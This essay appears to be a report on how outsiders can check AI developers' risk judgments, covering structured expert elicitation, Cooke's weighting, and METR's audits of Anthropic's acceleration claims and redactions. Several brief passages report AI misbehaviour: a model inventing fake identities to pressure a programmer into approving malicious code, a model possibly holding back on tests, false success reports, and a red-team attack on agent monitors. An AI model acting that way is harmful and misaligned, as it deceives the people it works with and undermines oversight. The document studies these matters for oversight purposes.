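If experts' probabilities for Heron ranged from 5% to 70%, the developer could run a structured expert elicitation, a fixed procedure for collecting, testing and combining experts' numerical judgments, rather than pick one expert to believe. Engineers and public health agencies use such procedures to estimate what nobody can measure, such as how a reactor would behave in an accident that has never happened. Roger Cooke, the mathematician behind one of the main protocols, wrote in Resources' *Respectability Looming for Expert Judgment* (2016) that scientists use expert judgment all the time "but would rather not talk about it". Structured elicitation is useful to an auditor because it produces documents at every step.

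### Delphi and IDEA

Delphi dates from the 1960s. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) describes a process in which experts read the same briefing and separately give probabilities with written reasons. A facilitator then circulates an anonymous summary of where they agree, where they differ and what the outliers argued. The experts revise their answers, and the rounds continue until the answers settle. The file contains the briefing, the summaries, and every round's estimates and reasons. An auditor could see that one of Heron's assessors dropped from 40% to 15% after the second summary, and check whether that summary gave more space to the reassuring arguments. But the auditor could not tell from the file whether the assessor was persuaded or just tired of being the outlier.

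*Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments* (Hemming, Hanea and colleagues, 2020) describes the steps of IDEA, which stands for investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate. Each expert studies the problem and makes a private estimate. The experts then see and discuss each other's estimates, and each makes a second private estimate. The organisers combine the second estimates, usually by a simple average. The experts use the discussion to share evidence and clear up the wording, and they don't have to agree.

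For each quantity, an expert gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value and a best estimate, and then the probability that the true value lies within the range. An assessor asked how many of the next 100 long jobs Heron will finish might answer 30, 70 and 55, with 80% confidence in the range. Hemming and colleagues report that this order of questions reduces overconfidence. An auditor can compare each person's two private answers to see what the discussion changed. Numerical answers would also have avoided the coarse options in Anthropic's Opus 4.6 survey.

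### Ten questions with known answers

An expert can follow either protocol perfectly and still be bad at estimating. Cooke's classical model tests for this by scoring each expert's answers against the facts, which kappa does not do.

The organisers write test questions from the experts' own field, usually 10 to 15 of them. They know the answers, or soon will, and the experts do not. For each quantity, an expert states three values, called the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. The expert thinks the truth has a 5% chance of being below the first, a 50% chance of being below the second and a 95% chance of being below the third. These values create four intervals with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. Two experts who answer ten questions might do as follows:

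| | Below 5% value | 5% to 50% | 50% to 95% | Above 95% value | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected count | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | |
| Expert A | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.002 |
| Expert B | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.83 |

The calibration score shows how surprising the counts would be if the expert's probabilities were right. Cooke and Goossens (2008), in *TU Delft expert judgment data base*, give the formula. For *N* questions, let *s* be the share of true answers that fell in an interval and *p* the probability the expert gave to that interval. Then add up over the four intervals:

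T = 2N × Σ s ln(s / p)

For expert A, this gives

T = 20 × [2 × 0.3 × ln(0.3 / 0.05) + 2 × 0.2 × ln(0.2 / 0.45)] ≈ 15.0

For expert B, T is about 0.89. The score is the probability that a chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom, a standard reference for such counts, would be at least as large as T. If A's probabilities were right, chance would produce counts this far off only about twice in a thousand tries. A is overconfident, since the truth fell outside A's 90% ranges six times out of ten. B has the highest possible score on ten questions, because the number of answers in each interval must be a whole number.

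Experts can score fairly well by being vague. Someone whose ranges are wide enough to always contain the truth, with five true answers on each side of their medians, scores 0.55. Cooke therefore adds an information score, which rewards narrow ranges. For each question, it is the sum over the intervals of *p* ln(*p* / *r*), where *r* is the share of the whole scale that an interval covers. The scale runs slightly beyond the lowest and highest values any expert gave. On a scale from 0 to 100, quantiles of 20, 30 and 40 score 1.16, while 10, 30 and 90 score only 0.17.

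An expert's weight is the calibration score multiplied by the average information score. If A always gave ranges like the first and B ranges like the second, A's weight would be about 0.002 and B's about 0.14. B would count more than 60 times as much, although A sounds better informed. Experts whose calibration falls below a cutoff get no weight. The analyst chooses the cutoff that gives the combined forecast the best score on the test questions. In 15 of the 45 panels that Cooke and Goossens reviewed, one expert received all the weight.

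Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked whether the scheme rewards honesty on each question, and it may not when there are few questions. An expert who is sure of all ten answers could raise the calibration score from 0.55 to 0.83 by deliberately missing one answer on each side. Cooke and Goossens reply that experts maximise their expected weight by stating their true beliefs over a large number of questions, but this doesn't cover a set of only ten.

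This method leaves the most complete record of the three. Cooke and Goossens publish every expert's answers, the true values and the scores, so an outsider can recalculate the weight given to each expert. They also publish the experts' names, but not who gave which answers. They always record the experts' reasoning but only sometimes publish it. Everyone involved agrees on the method before seeing its result, which would make it harder for a developer to choose whichever weighting supported a release.

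### Whether the weights help

Cooke's weights beat a simple average in 44 of the 45 panels. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that the comparison may have favoured Cooke's method because it used the method's own scoring formula. The comparison also tested the weights on the same questions used to set them.

Clemen therefore removed one test question at a time, recalculated the weights and predicted the missing answer. The weighted forecast won in 9 of 14 studies, which would happen by luck about one time in five if the two methods were equally good. Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, checked half of these results and confirmed them, but argued that the test was unfair. Removing a question shifts weight from the experts who answered it well to those who answered it badly, just before the forecast has to predict that answer. Cooke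 instead split the questions in half, set the weights on one half and tested them on the other. The weighted forecast then won 20 of 26 runs.

A larger test favoured the weights. In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) examined 49 newer studies, with an average of about 11 experts and 12 test questions each. They set the weights on 80% of the questions and tested them on the rest, and the weights beat the simple average in 42 studies. The weighted forecasts were slightly less well calibrated (0.43 against 0.54), so their advantage came from narrower ranges. That may be a good trade for someone pricing a flood barrier, but a developer that narrows its range for Heron's risk may exclude the possibility that should have delayed the release.

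Cooke and colleagues also tested whether some experts are better than others by randomly shuffling the answers within each panel a thousand times. If differences between experts were just luck, the real panel's average calibration should have beaten 95% of its shuffled versions in two or three of the 49 studies. It did so in 20. This is good evidence that skill differs, at least across similar questions answered in one study. But a particular set of weights may still be unreliable. In a study of melting ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 test questions, leaving out three questions could move an expert's weight from zero to 100%.

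Much of the benefit may come from asking experts for ranges. The usual method, averaging everyone's best guesses, typically produced errors 1.65 times as large as those of Cooke's weighted forecasts and 1.46 times as large as those of an equally weighted forecast built from the experts' full ranges. A developer could therefore get most of the improvement without writing the test questions that Cooke's weights require. Hemming and colleagues, who added Cooke's weights to an IDEA study of the Great Barrier Reef, likewise found that weighting can help but is not guaranteed to.

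For an auditor, the scores may be more useful than the weights. In an earlier version of their analysis, *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (2019), Cooke and colleagues reported that only 133 of 516 experts had calibration scores above 5%. On a panel about how radioactive material moves through soil, all four experts, and every combination of them, scored about 0.0001. Without test questions, the people who commissioned that study would have received an average of the four specialists' estimates that looked credible.

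Some low scores are undeserved, however, because the formula assumes that the test questions are independent. One unexpected jump in oil prices may make an expert miss five questions about oil in the same direction. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) reports simulations in which the standard score rejected up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts when it should have rejected 5%. It also reports that in three real studies, 18 to 21 questions contained only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

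### Reactors that had not melted down

American nuclear regulators have used formal elicitation for decades. In 1975 they published the Reactor Safety Study, which a review committee criticised three years later. Its successor, NUREG-1150, estimated the risk of severe accidents at five nuclear plants. Experts estimated what experiments could not, including how often parts would fail and how an accident would progress. According to *Use of expert judgment in NUREG-1150*, the NUREG-1150 team designed its formal process in response to the committee's criticism and to later comments on its own draft. The team also analysed the uncertainty comprehensively, unlike the earlier study.

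*Expert Opinion in Risk Analysis* (Hora and Iman, 1989) lists the principles behind the elicitation process, including choosing experts with diverse opinions, training them to avoid common biases and documenting the findings completely. An entire published volume, *Evaluation of Severe Accident Risks*, covers a single panel's work on six questions about events inside the reactor vessel. Outsiders can examine how the panel reached its numbers, but severe accidents are too rare to check most of those numbers against reality.

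The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission updated its advice in 2024 with *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities*, which sets out ten steps, from defining the problem to documenting the results and putting them through peer review. The guidance warns staff not to use judgment to make up for inadequate evidence in a company's safety submission. A regulator could usefully apply the same rule to AI developers, since a panel's opinion of Heron is a poor substitute for a test the developer could have run.

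The NRC wants a panel to represent the "center, body, and range" of what the technical community thinks. Cooke's aim is different, and the difference matters most when one expert disagrees with the rest. Cooke and Goossens quote older NRC advice on earthquakes, which suggested that an outlier on a panel of five might deserve a weight of 1/100 instead of 1/5, to reflect opinion in the wider field. Under Cooke's method, the same outlier could get all the weight by doing best on the test questions. If one of Heron's assessors is alarmed and the others are not, a developer should want to know how good that assessor's earlier predictions were before averaging the assessors' judgments.

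### From hacking tasks to the odds of an attack

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, tried using IDEA to estimate how much a model's hacking ability would help real criminals, a question that benchmark scores don't answer. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked experts about a criminal group attacking a large company. Forecasters in another study had put the group's chance of creating and installing malware at 25% without AI. The experts re-estimated that chance for a group with an AI model, given the hardest task the model could solve in Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises. They did this for five tasks, which had taken the fastest human teams between 7 minutes and five and a half hours to solve.

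SaferAI invited 20 experts. Eleven accepted and seven finished, and the researchers excluded the answers of two people who had misread the question. The online workshop lasted two hours, and participants who could accept payment received $200. For each task, the experts had seven and a half minutes to read and estimate, five to discuss and two and a half to revise. They estimated that the models of the time raised the chance of success to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest tasks would raise it to 40–65%.

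The experts worked in two groups, which came to opposite views. One thought a model that could solve hard exercises would greatly help criminals with limited skills. The other thought real attacks were too messy for isolated exercises to reveal much. For the fourth task, which had taken humans about four hours, the final answers were 55%, 60% and 60% in the first group and 33% and 33% in the second. No expert gave an answer equal to the average, 48%. The individual answers, which Murray and colleagues published, also show that one person in the first group moved from 40% to 55% after talking to experts who had said 55% and 60%. The table gives that person's original reasons but not the reason for the change.

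This workshop covered one of six steps in one type of attack. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a fuller version, in which experts estimate tens of quantities, each at five levels of AI ability. With 30 quantities, each expert would make 150 estimates, which would take almost a full working week at the workshop's pace of 15 minutes per estimate. The method therefore spreads the two rounds over a longer period.

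### Experts and superforecasters on faster research

METR ran a pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute on a question closer to Heron's threshold, the chance that AI progress would become three times as fast at some point before 2029 (METR, 2025, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*). They asked eight experts with experience in AI research or AI forecasting, and ten superforecasters, who have outstanding records in general forecasting. The experts' median estimate was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%.

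Participants in the pilot also estimated how particular evidence would change their answers. If AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the medians would be 20.5% and 18%, which would remove most of the disagreement. Outperforming them on day-long tasks would barely change the answers, because many participants already expected it. An auditor could use answers like these to hold panelists to what they said would change their minds.

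The two groups disagreed far more about the consequences. For each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving in a year, the experts' median estimate was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Some individual answers differed by several orders of magnitude. METR called some of the summary figures fragile because so few people took part. It did not report what the pilot cost.

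Both groups can eventually learn who was closer on the speed of research, though even that will take judgment, because METR defined progress by comparing the economic value of different models, as an imaginary panel of experts would assess it. The institute also compared participants' forecasts with their accuracy on unrelated general-knowledge questions. That accuracy is probably weak evidence of their skill here, since Cooke and Goossens report that such questions do not predict how well experts do in their own field.

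Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) said that useful estimates require experts who know both AI and a field such as biology or hacking, and that few people know both. They left open whether superforecasters could take their place. *Scalable Delphi* proposes using language models as panellists, which would be cheap and fast enough to repeat whenever the evidence changed. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied Cooke's method to panels of models, which answered 85.9% of exam questions correctly when their weights came from five test questions per subject, and 87.4% when they came from fifty.

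Simulated panellists might estimate quantities well when the written evidence already covers them, but they are much less useful for recording hands-on judgment because they have not spent three weeks working with Heron.

### Test questions about Heron

Cooke's method needs test questions that resemble the real ones. Cooke and Goossens advise analysts who can't find any to pursue a more modest aim, such as describing the range of expert opinion. No developer has a set of past AI catastrophes to ask about, and it would take thousands of answers to check whether events an expert calls one-in-a-thousand happen that rarely.

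Heron's developer could still test its assessors on the model's behaviour over the next few weeks. Hemming and colleagues say that test questions should ideally ask for predictions, and a company with thousands of employees using a model produces answers every day. Before anyone knows the results, assessors could give their three values for questions such as:

- In how many of 200 randomly chosen coding jobs next week will Heron report success when the program fails its tests?
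- How many of 50 new research tasks, each a day long, will it complete?
- In how many of 300 long sessions will a person have to step in during the first hour?
- How many of 100 literature summaries will contain an invented source?

An outside organisation should choose the sessions at random and count the results, since staff could otherwise steer Heron towards the outcomes they had predicted. It should also write some of the questions, or the company might choose easy ones.

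Calleo's warning applies strongly here. If Heron turns out better than everyone expected, most of these answers will be wrong in the same direction, and a good assessor will look overconfident. Adding questions about Heron would help only to a limited extent. By Calleo's formula, if every pair of questions had a correlation of at least 0.25, any number of them would be worth at most about 15 independent ones. The developer should therefore include questions about other models and keep each assessor's scores from one release to the next.

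The six-week schedule is tight but probably manageable. Assessors could use Heron for two weeks, then spend a day answering both the test questions and the real question about the research threshold. The results would arrive over the next two weeks, leaving time for a discussion and a second private estimate. Assembling a new panel of outside experts for every release would be much slower, so the developer would need people who had agreed in advance to take part.

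An assessor's good scores on these questions would justify more trust in their judgment of whether Heron can do a researcher's job, but not of whether someone will use it to build a weapon.

The final number can also hide what the assessor noticed. Two people may both give Heron a 30% chance of having reached the threshold, one because it planned an experiment unusually well and the other because it seemed to be holding back. The developer would follow up the first impression with harder research tasks and the second with a search for deception, but wouldn't know to do either from an average of 30%. The developer should therefore keep each estimate together with the sessions that most influenced it. If an assessor can cite only a general impression, their scores on earlier predictions would help an auditor decide how seriously to take it.

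## Testing the model again or auditing the developer's records

An outsider who doubts a developer's verdict on Heron can test the model and form a separate view. This hands-on reassessment can show that the verdict is wrong, however carefully the company reasoned. The outsider can also do a record audit, which means reading the transcripts, survey answers and estimates behind the verdict and interviewing the people who reached it. An audit can show that the company left out evidence or reasoned badly, even if the verdict is right. METR (2026) did some of each in its review of Anthropic's February Risk Report. It caught a miscounted survey answer but accepted the report's conclusion, partly because of its own tests.

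### What ten days with a model can show

METR's evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 relied mainly on information from Anthropic, but METR also tested the model for ten business days. It used Anthropic's API, the interface programs use to send requests to a model, and could read the model's reasoning as well as its answers. One task was to do open-ended research and write a report, and another was a restricted version of a public AI research competition.

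Anthropic wrote in the system card that the findings from METR's "external testing" were consistent with Anthropic's own view that the risk from automated research was low. That description makes METR's agreement sound more independent than it was. Most of METR's evidence came from Anthropic, so an error in it could have misled both organisations.

METR (2026) had another ten business days of API access for Claude Opus 5.5, and used five tasks. It wanted to know whether the model would dramatically speed up research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. It said it was not trying to verify whether Anthropic had met any particular threshold in its policy. Testing can help predict the model's effect on research, but it does little to show whether AI had already sped that research up. For example, someone with access to Heron can test whether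 it fixes a bug, but the test won't show whether its developer has just made two years of progress in one year.

Even on questions that suit testing, outsiders may run out of hard tasks. In June, METR (2026) gave 38 of its hardest software tasks to Claude Mythos 5, hoping to quickly set an upper limit on the model's ability. The model solved some that no public model METR had tried could solve, and METR could not set a limit. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks in METR's time-horizon suite would take a person 16 hours or more. METR still judged that Mythos 5 was roughly on trend, and took some reassurance from a little extra evidence that Anthropic had shared. It also noticed that the model sometimes misread subtle instructions and, in open-ended research, chose poor measures of success. METR's testers were therefore judging the model partly by how it had behaved when they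 used it, as Anthropic's staff had done with Mythos Preview.

Short tests also miss rare faults. Suppose Heron deletes a file it should have kept in one of every 500 long sessions. A tester who runs 100 sessions in ten days has an 18% chance of seeing this, and would need about 1,500 sessions for a 95% chance. The developer's employees may run that many in a day, so the fault is more likely to appear in the company's logs than in the tester's notes. An auditor could look for it there if the company kept the logs.

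Other faults are missing from the records because nobody at the company knows about them. METR's *Updates* describes how a METR staff member spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. An auditor who only read the documents would have learned why Anthropic trusted those systems, but probably wouldn't have found the vulnerabilities.

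### Eleven weeks with Anthropic's data

METR's investigation of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research was mostly an audit of records. It ran from August 12 to October 29, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR committed the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. It also saw Anthropic's forecasts for a future model.

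Brinsa reports that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models during this work. However, METR had tested an early version of one of them through the API in its separate evaluation of Mythos 5.2. That version appears in the November assessment as "Model 3 Early".

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote METR's finding that Anthropic had made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before October 2025. (The two periods are not quite the same length of history as METR's main comparison, but they give much the same picture.)

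The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the company had also used for Mythos Preview. METR estimated that scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa points out that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other ways of analysing the same scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. Taking all its evidence together, METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3.

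The records were most useful for information about unreleased models, which testing through a public API could not have provided. Adding newer internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. As Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), these models also make it much harder to believe that Anthropic made one big jump with Mythos Preview and then went back to its old pace, which someone could argue from released models alone. METR also learned when each model became available to most employees, so it could put unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones.

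The cause of the acceleration was harder to establish. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October. Anthropic's employees disagreed. One researcher said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but now tried far more ideas with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. The 80% figure is a judgment by METR's staff, based partly on employees' judgments about how their work would have gone without AI. In her commentary on the assessment, Cotra noted that Anthropic had redacted METR's reasons for believing that AI was now the main cause.

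METR's team was not unanimous even about the doubling. According to Mowshowitz, the team went into the audit not expecting substantial acceleration. If so, its conclusion is somewhat more credible, because the auditors were not just confirming what they already believed. But they had spent eleven weeks among people who felt that AI was making them much faster, which may have influenced them.

### From "not yet" to "met"

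An auditor can also follow one of Anthropic's judgments through several documents. In its August 2026 Risk Report, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported this to investors, and also that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code Anthropic merged.

Anthropic was less definite in the private version, which METR could read. Brinsa reports that the company's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one leading indicator in this version implied a 1.97-fold acceleration. METR suggested that readers would have learned more if Anthropic had called this roughly two instead of less than two.

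In the safety policy's example, doubling the rate of progress means 81-fold growth in a year, while multiplying it by 1.97 would mean 76-fold growth. Nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough to tell the two apart.

The public sentence accurately reported Anthropic's best guess but left out how uncertain it was. Readers needed to know this because an uncertain estimate just below a threshold leaves a good chance that the true value is above it. METR's later index figures give a rough idea of that chance. If the best estimate is 1.9 and the upper limit is 2.8, there is a nearly 40% chance that the true ratio is at least two. The Opus 4.6 survey had hidden the same kind of uncertainty by giving employees only one answer option for everything below 50%.

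METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, and Chan and Huamani quote its view that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Two months earlier, in the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic had cited METR's findings to support its own view that the model's effect on research was in line with current trends. METR's two assessments may be consistent, because each addressed a different question. METR had also seen far more of Anthropic's records by November.

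On November 10, Anthropic replaced "may imminently meet" in its securities filing with a statement that it had met its threshold for dramatically faster research. The policy allowed it to base that statement on the progress it expected from future models.

Outsiders can do little to check this kind of judgment at the time the company makes it. Nobody can test a model that does not exist yet, and Anthropic had redacted details of its forecasts from METR's assessment. Outsiders could later compare the forecasts with what happened, but only if Anthropic published them.

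The amendment came five days after METR published its audit, but the timing is not enough to establish that the audit made Anthropic change its mind. Anthropic had the right to redact METR's text, so it had probably read the findings before it wrote "may imminently meet". But it was also about to sell shares to the public, and its lawyers may have asked for the change because a company can face lawsuits if it misleads investors. An auditor with the drafts of the filing could find out who proposed the new wording and why.

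### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's assessment without METR's consent. Bot Mutiny lists what METR saw but could not describe: key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. In a post on X, Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who serves as its Responsible Scaling Officer, agreed with many of METR's conclusions. He conceded that the redactions would make METR's work harder for outsiders to check, but said that the missing details were commercially sensitive and might help rival laboratories speed up. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) had also given possible use by malicious actors as a reason to keep some safety information private.

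These are good reasons to hide a training method. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the industry to slow down, and publishing instructions for speeding up would conflict with that. The same reasons are much weaker grounds for leaving the private report's doubts out of the public one. A competitor learns nothing about how to train a model from the words "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor". Readers cannot tell how many of the redactions in METR's assessment hide awkward estimates rather than training methods, because the company being assessed decided what to remove.

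It is also unclear which way the redactions biased the public version. Fast progress may attract investors, but it may also alarm regulators. Mowshowitz thinks METR was implying that it had a stronger case for acceleration than it was allowed to publish. If so, the redactions made the acceleration look less certain than METR believed it was.

Audits do not always lose this much evidence. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, of the risk that a developer's own AI agents might act against it. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where the report said so. This risk is probably easier to discuss without revealing how a company trains its models. Whether AI is speeding up research is about as close to a developer's trade secrets as a safety question can get,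 so outsiders may always see less of the evidence on it.

Anthropic also had some control over what METR examined. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, but Anthropic dropped this check partway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. Anthropic could also decline individual requests, though Brinsa reports that METR got more access than it had expected. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) lists the lack of unrestricted access among the assessment's important limitations. A company that can cancel a check can keep the result from the public without redacting anything, though in this case METR did disclose that the check had been planned.

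### Readers now have to trust METR

METR wrote that the redactions left the public relying on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Since the audit, outsiders have had to trust METR's staff instead of Anthropic's officer, but both based their conclusions on conversations and internal data, most of which outsiders still can't see.

Cotra (2026) described this problem in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, six weeks before the assessment came out. If evaluators examine a company and report only a verdict, nobody can tell whether they did a good job, and companies can get away with choosing friendly evaluators. Cotra accepts that outside scientists will have to trust evaluators not to lie, but thinks they should see enough evidence to form their own judgments on hard scientific questions rather than have to trust the evaluators'. METR's assessment meets this standard for the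 index, where readers can see how much the estimate depends on the method, but not for the 80% figure.

METR disclosed its conflicts of interest. It took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of the models, mostly to analyse data. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

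Gyges (2026) answers no to the title question of *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would probably require METR to withdraw.

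Gyges is right that METR has no power to insist on anything. The worry about friendships is also reasonable, since people in the experiment with buyers' and sellers' agents leaned towards their own side even when they had no money at stake. But METR can afford to lose a client. It had raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, and says it has also worked with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It has also twice published reviews that found serious fault with Anthropic's Risk Reports, which a captive reviewer would be unlikely to do. Any bias is more likely to affect small choices that nobody outside can check, such as whether to call something "plausible" or "likely".

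An audit is also limited by the material that the company provides. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided redacted and unredacted drafts of its report, internal documents, written answers and interviews with staff. METR said at the time that its practices would not be robust to a developer that tried to game the review. A developer acting in bad faith could have provided much the same material. METR assumed good faith, and there is no sign that it was wrong to do so.

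Closer access should make this harder. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people now work in the company's offices with its equipment and internal tools. They may find evidence that nobody thought to show them or that someone preferred to withhold. However, Anthropic kept the right to require redactions of some sensitive findings, so METR will learn more from this access than its readers will. The six will also make many more friends at Anthropic, which could make their judgments less independent.

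### A second opinion on the same evidence

Anthropic could let outsiders test METR's judgment without publishing more secrets. It could give a second team the same unredacted evidence, keep METR's conclusions from them, and publish both teams' estimates. If METR put the acceleration at 2 and the other team at 1.2, readers would learn that the answer depended heavily on who did the audit. Anthropic already works with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture, and is talking to several more. Ideally, somebody other than Anthropic would choose the second team, for the reason Cotra gives. Mowshowitz would go further and have Congress subpoena the full report.

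A government institute would be a natural candidate, since it does not depend on a developer for its funding. These institutes already do hands-on testing. Bot Mutiny reports that when the UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5, the model invented fake identities to pressure a real programmer into approving malicious code. The institute said its investigations had found no evidence of real-world harm. It discovered this behaviour by running the model and watching what it did. An institute that made such a discovery could then ask whether the developer's staff had ever noticed anything similar.

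Heron's outside reviewers could work in the same order. They would test the model for ten days without knowing the company's conclusion, write down how likely they thought it was that Heron had reached the research threshold, and only then open the records. METR could not do this for Mythos 5.1, because its main evidence was information from Anthropic. If the reviewers estimated 40% and then found that the company had estimated 5%, they would know to look for whatever had reassured the company's staff, and could test the model again to check whether it was true. They should also draw some sessions at random from the logs, since the company will have chosen the ones in the file.

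If the developer still insists on redactions, it could agree at the start to publish the redacted passages after two years, when most of its methods would be out of date. The reviewers would then know, as they wrote, that other people would eventually see whether the redacted evidence supported their conclusions.
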